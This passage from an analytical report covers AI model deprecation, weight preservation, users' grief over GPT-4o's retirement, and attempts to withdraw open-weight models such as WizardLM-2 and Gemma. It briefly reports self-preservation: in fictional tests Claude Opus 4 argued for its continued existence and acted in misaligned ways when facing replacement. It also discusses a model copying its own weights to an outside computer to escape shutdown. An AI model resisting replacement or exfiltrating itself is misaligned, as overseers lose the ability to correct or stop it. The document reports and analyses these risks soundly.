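OpenAI also changes some models in place. In May 2026 it updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Even a pinned model's behaviour can shift a little, because the developer may change the safety classifiers and other software around it. The developer could add a new filter to an old snapshot to block dangerous answers, but a filter would do little about flattery because it can't make an answer franker.

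The developer eventually deprecates the version, which means announcing a retirement date and recommending a replacement. The version keeps working until that date. Requests to the old name then fail, and the customer's product may stop working if nobody has switched it over.

In a chat application, the developer decides when users move to a new model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. Custom GPTs, assistants that users set up with their own instructions, also moved automatically, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone halfway through a long conversation about a divorce could therefore get the rest of the advice from a model that behaves differently.

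### How much notice the developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models in its API, and three months' notice for specialised variants and image models. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

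| Version | Where access ends | Notice | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, most plans | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| o3 | OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
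| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's API | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

The three months' notice for GPT-4o in the API seems inconsistent with OpenAI's six-month minimum, and the company's schedule gives no reason for the difference. Shutdown dates can also change. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum relaying a company email, lists 23 July 2026 for one speech model, but OpenAI's later schedule lists 6 January 2027.

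A company can withdraw a model from its consumer product long before it withdraws it from the API. Developers will have had access to GPT-4o for eleven months longer than most ChatGPT users, some of whom had protested against losing it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT, it said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it inside Custom GPTs until 3 April. Throughout the eleven months, other companies could still offer GPT-4o to the public in apps built on its API snapshots.

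Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their own cloud platforms and set their own retirement dates, so a version may remain available there after the retirement date on Anthropic's schedule.

### Old snapshots after a correction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives one million answers a day to questions about personal decisions and that 5% of them are sycophantic, or 50,000 a day. The developer releases a version in which the rate is 0.5%. If everyone switched, the count would fall to 5,000. But 40% of use stays on the old snapshot, so the daily count is:

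$$0.4\times1{,}000{,}000\times0.05+0.6\times1{,}000{,}000\times0.005=20{,}000+3{,}000=23{,}000$$

The new version gives sycophantic answers a tenth as often as the old snapshot, but the total number has fallen by only 54%. The old snapshot produces about 87% of those that remain. More training would barely help, since 20,000 sycophantic answers a day would remain even if the new version gave none. Persuading customers who account for half of the old snapshot's use to switch would reduce the total to 14,000 a day. To reach 5,500, the developer would have to cut the old snapshot's share of total use to about 1%.

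Keeping the old snapshot available causes 18,000 more sycophantic answers a day than a complete switch would. If the developer announces the snapshot's retirement on the day it releases the correction, and nobody switches before the deadline, the extra answers total about 1.1 million with 60 days' notice and 3.3 million with six months' notice. Some customers will switch early, which will lower these totals. But those who stay may include companies that liked the warmth, such as makers of companion apps, and their users may get flattery in more than 5% of answers.

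A correction can therefore reach some users of a developer's models much later than others. OpenAI took about five days to remove the sycophantic GPT-4o update from ChatGPT, but a fault in a pinned snapshot can last for months. People who use an advice app usually can't see which snapshot it runs on, so they don't know that a correction exists and hasn't reached them.

OpenAI's safety exception would let it retire a snapshot quickly if the snapshot turned out to help people make weapons. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a model that sides too readily with its users. If a developer used such an exception for every contested value, customers could no longer rely on the six months.

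Pinning also protects people from bad updates. The two GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's schedule date from August and November 2024, so customers pinned to either in April 2025 would not have received that month's sycophantic update.

### Why customers and researchers want stable versions

A business writes its instructions to a model by trial and error, tests its product with them, and may promise its own customers a certain standard. OpenAI advises its customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers before they switch. The business has to repeat this work each time a model is replaced.

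Customers that fine-tuned a model lose more when it is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on, so a company that trained its own tone or refusals into GPT-4o will lose them in January 2027. Eight days earlier, OpenAI will stop the remaining customers of its self-serve fine-tuning platform from starting new training jobs, so the company may have to reproduce its value choice with a prompt.

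Researchers need old versions so that others can check their results. In *Feature Request*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". The need is particularly strong in research on values. If a developer claims to have halved a model's sycophancy, an outsider can test the claim only by putting the same questions to both versions, which is impossible once either is gone. The Oversight Board's study of political refusals will have the same problem when developers retire the models it covers.

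### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also pledged to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a guidance page for such users.

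Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers still have things to learn from old models. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it engaged in what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviour. The last reason, which Anthropic describes as the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences that retirement affects.

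Anthropic first applied the full process to Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying users of its chat application can still use the model, and that others can request API access. The company chose Opus 3 because many users loved its character and researchers found it unusually interesting. In its interview the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

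Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models and acted partly as a precaution. It did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Under this arrangement, Opus 3's old behaviour, including its value choices, stayed in use after the model was retired. That seems less troubling than the pinned advice app, because people who pick Opus 3 from a menu know they are choosing an old model.

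The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic concedes that the setting can bias the answers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected complaints from users who had heard much more distress from Sonnet 3.6 in their own conversations. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, he replies that the setting of those conversations shapes the answers too.

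Storing the weights might do little for a model's welfare. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* compares it to storing a person's DNA. If someone later used that DNA to create a happy human, the dead person would not have survived or been compensated for past harm. Unlike DNA, weights encode most of a model's psychology, but the essay replies that even a perfect psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't amount to survival. If a model reasoned the same way, a promise to keep its weights would not reassure it, which would also undermine part of the safety argument. The essay still supports the commitment, mainly as a precedent for avoiding irreversible steps.

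The case for keeping weights doesn't depend on the welfare argument. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismisses that argument as science fiction but fully supports archiving.

### Keeping weights and keeping access

Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model available to users. Meditations on Digital Minds reports estimates of under $100 a year to store one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights, but these are rough because the essay's writer got them by asking three AI models. Mowshowitz explains that to keep a model available, a company has to keep it compatible with changing systems. It also has to leave expensive machines ready for requests or make users wait while the model starts.

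A rollback is easy while the old version is still running or has only just stopped. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Rolling back to a version stored for two years would be possible but would take more work. The developer would need both the weights and the software that runs them, and would have to test the old model against dangers and tricks discovered since. If the developer has deleted every copy, it can only train a new model and try to make it behave like the old one.

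Anthropic's promise doesn't cover candidate versions that the company trained but never used much, although one of those might have had better values. It also lapses if the company ceases to exist, so Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Some users asked Anthropic to publish the weights instead. Mowshowitz objects that this would expose trade secrets and might not be good for the models. It would also put copies beyond Anthropic's control.

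### The case for deleting weights

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic may have promised too much. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines that a model that has been in use for some time turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or improving itself. The company must then be able to shut it down quickly. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them to an outside computer. Häggström argues that when the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless and Anthropic should break its promise. He thinks such a case is plausible and concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

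He accepts the research argument for preservation and takes the welfare argument seriously. But he rejects preserving weights as a way to stop models from resisting shutdown. He thinks a company that has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its model should not have built that model.

One of Häggström's readers proposed a compromise. The company would move the dangerous weights to a high-security facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and set a date for permanent deletion. This would make it much harder for a model to copy itself out, but someone with access to the building might still be able to steal the weights.

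Meditations on Digital Minds finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". It considers the reply that an unconditional promise of preservation would help humans make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, since such systems might cooperate in return. The essay doubts that anyone would believe such a promise, and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. Anthropic's announcement has no such exception.

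Häggström's argument applies to dangerous capabilities and gives little reason to delete a model because its values are contested. A stolen copy of a flattering assistant would do limited harm, and the developer might need the original to find out how the flattery arose, or to restore it after a change of mind. Refusal rules are a harder case, because a model that answers too many dangerous requests may reflect a disputed value choice and also be hazardous. The developer can end public access to such a model at once and decide about deletion later, but the model could be stolen in the meantime. How long the developer should wait depends on how well it can guard the weights and how much it still expects to learn from them.

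## Users' attachment to earlier versions

A company that stores a retired model's weights could bring the model back, but until then the people who talked to it every day have lost it. Some ChatGPT users reacted to the loss of GPT-4o as they would to a death.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its release in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. At the launch event, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no transition period. When users reopened old conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 answered. OpenAI told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task.

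Users protested within hours of losing GPT-4o, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using it. Within a week all paying users could select it from the menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported. People on the free plan did not get it back. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their work.

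After restoring access to GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT could move a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Someone who had wanted GPT-4o back for comfort could therefore lose it when they were most upset. In October the company added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

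OpenAI also tried to make the newer models more appealing to GPT-4o's users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5.1 was released in November and was more conversational, and from December users could set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. The company kept GPT-5 available for three months after GPT-5.1 replaced it, and it postponed retiring an older voice mode that some users considered special.

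On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that the improvements users had asked for were now in place. Fortune (2026) reported that protesters begged Altman to keep the model. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with the promised "plenty of notice", although users had known since August that the model's future was uncertain.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day is a poor guide to how many people liked it best. By then only paying users could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu, which most people never do. Defaults strongly affect which model people use. According to figures from Altman quoted in Willison (2025), the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7% to 24% after GPT-5 began choosing for them. Even 0.1% could be 800,000 people, based on Daring Fireball's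 figure of 800 million ChatGPT users, though OpenAI may have calculated its share from the smaller number who use ChatGPT on a given day.

The GPT-4o snapshots in OpenAI's API are probably not the model these users missed. As Wu points out, OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, and on 17 February 2026 it withdrew the API name that pointed to that version.

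### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first wave of protest. Lai used X's official search tool to collect public English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and developed ten categories from them. Each then applied the categories to every post, and their judgements agreed closely.

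About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user, who had named theirs Rui, said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% expressed practical dependence. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. About 6% expressed both. These are shares of all posts, 59% of which fitted none of the ten categories. Of the rest, roughly two-thirds expressed attachment.

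Many users also complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Lai used lists of phrases to test whether posts with this complaint also tended to make claims about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, but only 31 posts used such wording. Lai's abstract calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" of collective protest. That goes further than the data, because everyone in the sample was already posting under a protest hashtag. A complaint about lost choice is also close in meaning to a claim that one has a right to choose, even if no phrase is on both lists.

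Wu's study, from August 2026, covers a longer period, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. The study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, to classify the 57,419 posts that had enough content. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes. Of the posts with reasons, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

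Nearly half of the classifiable posts also made a demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, including routing to other models | 21% |
| More control over which model one uses | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 13% |
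| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Fairer notice, transition or replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the weights | 4% |
| Compensation or similar redress | 1% |

These percentages are rough. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using five models and one human, but has not yet checked the coding of demands this way.

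The protest was largest around the final retirement in February 2026. By then OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and offered newer models with adjustable warmth, neither of which it had done the previous August. Notice also gives protesters time to organise, so the size of the protest doesn't show that notice is useless. But demands for access appeared in posts more than three times as often as demands for a fairer transition, which suggests that a better-managed retirement would not have been enough for many protesters.

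Neither study can show how common such attachment is among ChatGPT users. People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each, so a fairly small group of very active people may have written much of the material. Lai adds that people write such posts for an audience and may heighten their grief for effect. A technical fault may also have caused some of the anger in the first days. Altman said the system that chooses between GPT-5's versions broke on 7 August, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

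Hashtag samples also miss attached users who coped with the change. In August 2025 the journalist Joanna Stern texted with several people, some of them in romantic relationships with their chatbots, who told her GPT-5 had not changed much. Stern reported that ChatGPT's memory feature had kept the personality quirks and inside jokes. For these users, the companion's character seems to have depended more on the saved history than on the model's weights. To find out which reaction was more typical, OpenAI, or someone working with it, would have to survey a random sample of users before and after a model is replaced.

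### Earlier losses of companion chatbots

Lai summarises research on what happened when companies previously closed or changed companion chatbots. Banks interviewed users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who saw their companion as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned it. Most of the #keep4o posters resembled the second group. Fewer than 3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

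What happened at Replika, another companion app, is closer to retraining. In 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play. The companions remained available, but Ciriello and colleagues found that users took the change as equivalent to their companion's death. A correction can therefore cause grief even if the developer does not retire a model.

A Harvard Business School study cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) found that Replika users rated their relationship with the chatbot above those with close friends and below only those with close family. About 37% called it a partner. But people choose Replika because they want a companion, so users of a general assistant are probably less attached to it.

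Attachment also takes time to form. Wu cites a study that followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships generally developed gradually. If that holds for ChatGPT, few users will have become attached to a trait that the developer corrects within days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update of April 2025. Correcting a model's manner after more than a year as the default will hurt more people, because it will have become part of many users' lives.

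### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 scripted conversations written by a clinical psychologist, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Each had ten user messages. In one, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the assistant. The researchers ran every script five times with GPT-4o, with o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. An automatic grader scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these four:

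| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries as an AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice are not. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. So users who moved to the newer model would have been safer in some ways and less safe in others.

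Keeman and Keeman's test is too limited to establish their conclusion that the protesters misdiagnosed what had changed. Users complained about a difference in how warm the models are without being told to be, and the test could have hidden that difference because its system prompt told all three models to "be warm". Every model also scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The test used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers, and the GPT-4o available through the API may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. The first author's company makes the grader, which nobody has yet validated against human clinicians' ratings.

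The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic, and that people remembered its best moments and forgot the rest. Its crisis scores did vary much more than GPT-5-mini's. Its empathy scores varied only slightly more, though, and those of o4-mini, which hardly anyone mourned, varied the most. (Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation.)

A simpler explanation is that users who said "empathy" meant tone. One Reddit user, who missed GPT-4.5, complained that a short, cheerful paragraph had become a single sentence. None of the six scores measures this kind of change. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and Altman promised a warmer GPT-5. It seems that users lost a manner they liked, and that nobody has shown the older model understood distress better. The self-harm conversation suggests the reverse,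 and a user in that state could hardly have noticed that GPT-4o had missed the danger.

### What attached users are owed

The argument for the users begins with what OpenAI did. The company gave GPT-4o an engaging personality, made it the default for over a year and charged many people for access. Users learned its quirks and built routines around it, and some confided in it daily. They couldn't run it elsewhere because only OpenAI had the weights. Lai argues that a company that deliberately cultivates companion-like personas takes on obligations about how users' relationships with them end, and recommends archives, optional access to old versions and ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new model. Wu adds that a newer version with better test results does not replace the old one for someone whose established ways of using the model no longer work.

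Others regard the attachment as part of the fault. Futurism's *To the Curb* treats the return of GPT-4o as a sign that OpenAI is willing to give in to users hooked on sycophancy, which it links to delusions and breaks from reality. VentureBeat relays an argument that GPT-4o had shaped its users in ways that made it harder to retire. This could happen without any intention on the model's part. If training on users' approval makes a model flattering, and flattery wins devoted users, then the more flattering a model is, the more people will defend it when its developer tries to correct it. If those users could veto changes, the models that most need correction would be the hardest to correct.

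That is a good argument against a veto, but it doesn't show that a developer may ignore these users. No study has established that sycophancy caused their attachment to GPT-4o, and some missed its creativity or its place in their work. Sycophancy also differs from warmth, even if training for one can increase the other. And losing the model can hurt users even if they became attached to it for a bad reason. A doctor who thinks a patient should never have become dependent on a sedative will still reduce the dose gradually. If GPT-4o's critics are right about how dependent its users were, OpenAI had even more reason to withdraw it carefully.

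The protesters' posts are therefore much better evidence of the harm an abrupt change does than of whether the old behaviour was good. OpenAI had already made the mistake of assuming that behaviour users liked was good in April 2025, when it launched the sycophantic update partly because users liked it.

This supports users' claim to a careful transition, which would include adequate notice, a period in which both versions are available, a way to keep old conversations, settings that preserve harmless parts of the old model's manner, and help for people who take the loss badly. The drawback is that the contested behaviour continues for some weeks or months. If that behaviour is dangerous, the developer can shorten the period or, as OpenAI did, route only the risky conversations to another model, although users who value the old model for those conversations will object.

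Daring Fireball, which has little sympathy for users' attachment to old models, accepts that paying customers can expect some notice but thinks it unreasonable to expect the models to remain available forever. The developer would have to pay to keep an old model running and answer for its failures, including any failure to recognize a user in crisis. A more modest option is to correct the default model and leave the old one in a menu for adults who know what they are choosing. Anthropic has done this with Claude Opus 3, and it doesn't let users who prefer the old model block the correction for others. Keeping an old model available is also more commercially plausible than it sounds. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that in some cases developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date, though this option is out of reach for most individuals.

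How far even the modest version should extend depends on why the developer wants to retire the model. If the reason is cost, people willing to cover it have a reasonable case for keeping the model. But if the reason is that the model encourages delusions or sides with users against people who aren't in the conversation, users' consent isn't enough, because others bear some of the harm and a person in the middle of a delusion can't weigh the risk.

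OpenAI had mixed reasons for retiring GPT-4o. In January 2026 it cited low usage, improvements to newer models and its wish to focus on the models most people use. It had earlier said that one of GPT-5's advantages was that it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had also publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. Users could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI was saving money or had decided that their relationship with the model was bad for them. The most common demand in Wu's sample was for explanation and accountability, and a developer can explain its reasons even if it retires the old version.

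## What withdrawing an open-weight model achieves

A developer can't take back published weights the way OpenAI took back GPT-4o. If it regrets the release, it can still do several things, which affect different groups of users.

### Five steps and the copies they reach

Suppose a developer publishes an assistant's weights and decides two months later that the assistant agrees with people too easily. By then, some people are running it on their own computers, some are using it through a hosting company, and some have uploaded copies to other sites.

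| Step | Copies it reaches | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the files from the developer's own page | Future downloads from that page | Every copy that someone has already saved or uploaded elsewhere |
| Ask hosting sites and hosting companies to act | Public uploads that a site finds; models that a company runs for its customers | Private copies, file-sharing networks and sites that refuse |
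| End the developer's own hosted access | All use through the developer's servers | Everything that runs elsewhere |
| Change or terminate the licence | Later downloads under the new terms; users who obey, or whom the developer can find and sue | Users whose licence the developer can't revoke, and anyone it can't identify |
| Publish a corrected version | Users who switch, and software that loads the newest version automatically | Users who keep the old version |

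Deleting the files works best in the first hours, when few people have them. But the download page is also where the developer would post a warning or a corrected version, and people who find it empty may turn to a copy uploaded by someone else, which the developer can't edit.

A site such as Hugging Face can look for exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. But people routinely convert weights to a lower precision so they run on cheaper machines, which changes the hash even though the model behaves almost identically. The site then has to recognise the copy by its name or description. Companies that run the model for customers are fewer and easier to find, and for a very large model a handful of them could move most users to another version.

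Ending a model's licence does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants its rights irrevocably. A developer that released a model under it can offer new terms to later downloaders, but people who already have the model may keep using and sharing it. The developer then has little legal ground for asking a site to delete copies those people upload.

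A developer that writes its own licence can reserve the right to end it when a user breaks the terms. That doesn't help much with a regretted value choice, because users haven't broken the terms just because the developer has changed its mind about, for example, flattery. The developer also has to find out who is using the model and for what. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A licence probably has more influence on a large company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

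People who want a corrected version can download it. Some others will get it without choosing to, because software set to load the newest files under a model's name will load the corrected weights the next time it checks. A developer that replaces the files and explains why may therefore correct more copies than one that only deletes them. Users who liked how the old version behaved have the least reason to switch, and unlike customers on an old snapshot of a hosted model, they have no retirement date forcing them to.

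### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published two models, WizardLM-2 7B and the more capable WizardLM-2 8x22B, and removed them a few hours later. In a reply on Hugging Face, the team apologised and explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or otherwise harmful output required for every new model. The team hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again.

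By then several people had downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing software. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now effectively remove WizardLM-2 from the internet.

Most of the five steps were of no use here. The team had promised a public demo but hadn't opened it, so Microsoft had no hosted access to end. Both models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which Microsoft couldn't revoke. Microsoft kept full control only of a third model, WizardLM-2 70B, because the team hadn't yet published it, though it had planned to in the following days.

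The WizardLM team withdrew its model within hours, much faster than OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but copies stayed in circulation. How long it takes to correct an open-weight model depends much less on how fast the developer acts than on whether anyone saved the files before the withdrawal.

Missing a toxicity test doesn't show that a model is toxic, and WizardLM-2 may have been no worse than its competitors. People who kept copies couldn't know without testing it themselves. The test result would have helped them more than the deletion. The team's next post on Hugging Face, about three months later, announced a research paper and didn't mention the test.

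### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had answered a question about her by inventing a sexual assault allegation and linking to fake news articles as support. She also alleged a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".

Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, and did not intend it for consumer use or as a source of facts (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). By 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers can try its models, but the weights remained available.

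Senator Marsha Blackburn answered on 21 November with a second letter to Google's chief executive, which her office summarises in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had called the false statements "hallucinations" that no large language model can avoid, and had argued that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough. She objected that developers had already exported the same weights and built them into hundreds of applications. The removal did not stop those applications, so she argued that the model "has not been contained".

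She is right about the copies, and Google acknowledged that developers could still get Gemma. But Google's step fits its explanation. If the problem was people with no technical background asking a developer's tool factual questions, closing a website that needs no special hardware would reduce that use. It wouldn't protect Blackburn from applications that run Gemma under another name, where users might not know which model is answering.

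She also writes in her letter that more than 200 million people have downloaded Gemma. That figure is more likely a count of downloads, since one company's servers can fetch the same model many times. Nobody can tell from it how many copies are still in use.

Blackburn also argues that Google knew how to prevent the fault and chose to publish Gemma without the safeguards. She bases this on Google's hosted model, Gemini, which did not invent an allegation when given the same question. One answer from a different model is weak evidence. Gemini may be larger, and Google can add filters to it that published weights don't include. Still, Google had far more control over Gemma before it published the weights than it had by November.

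She told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could do that with Gemini, but with Gemma it could only stop its own distribution of the weights.

The case involves both a factual error, the invented crime, and a value choice about how readily a model should answer questions about accusations against named people. Google could train a new Gemma to decline more of these questions, but this would help only where someone installed the new version.

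### What the EU can demand

Blackburn had to rely on public pressure, but the European Union has a law that mentions recalling models. Its AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market under its own name, even if the model is free.

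Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, fit this power unevenly:

| Term | What the Act means by it | Does the definition mention models? |
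|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying something for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge | Yes, general-purpose models as well as AI systems |
| Withdrawal | Any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market | No, only AI systems |
| Recall | Any measure that aims to have deployers return an AI system to its provider, to take it out of service or to disable its use | No, only AI systems |

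The Act distinguishes models from systems. ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI's weights are part of the model underneath it. Article 93 lets the Commission request the withdrawal or recall of a model, but the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for systems. The July 2026 amendments didn't change those definitions, as shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy that marks the changes. A court would probably apply the definitions to models by analogy, because otherwise part of Article 93 would have no clear meaning.

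The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from service in the EU by refusing requests from there. Withdrawal is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights, because a user who sends the files back can keep an identical copy. The provider can't disable those copies remotely, so it can only ask people to stop using them.

That may be enough to comply, because the definitions cover measures that *aim* at a result. A developer could argue that it has recalled a model once it has deleted the files, written to the hosting sites and business users it knows of, and published a warning, even if thousands of copies are still running. Article 93 itself doesn't list what a recall of published weights must include.

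The wording also leaves out many of the people who hold copies. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall would not cover a hobbyist with Gemma on a laptop. Someone who uploads the weights again for fun may not be engaged in a commercial activity, and if they aren't, the upload doesn't count as "making available on the market". Article 93 requests go to the provider, and a site that only stores other people's uploads usually isn't one. If a company has built a product on the weights, national authorities normally enforce the rules for it, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. They would need to find a breach in the product itself. None of these powers reach copies outside the EU.

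Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective. These cases can end in fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall of popular open weights would almost certainly be ineffective in the ordinary sense of the word. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer for copies the developer cannot reach, and a court might well find such a fine unreasonable.

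The same regulation contains a power that suits open weights better. The Commission can stop a provider from making a model available, even before opening formal proceedings, if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. If it does this before the weights are released, there will be no downloaded copies to recall. But the Commission would have to learn of the danger before the release, and the WizardLM team didn't notice its own omission in time.

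Most disputed values would probably not justify any of these measures. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to significant effects on health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Small and old models can also agree with people too much, so a regulator would struggle to show that this risk is specific to advanced capabilities. That would be much easier to show for a model that readily helps with cyberattacks.

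### Enforcement since August 2026

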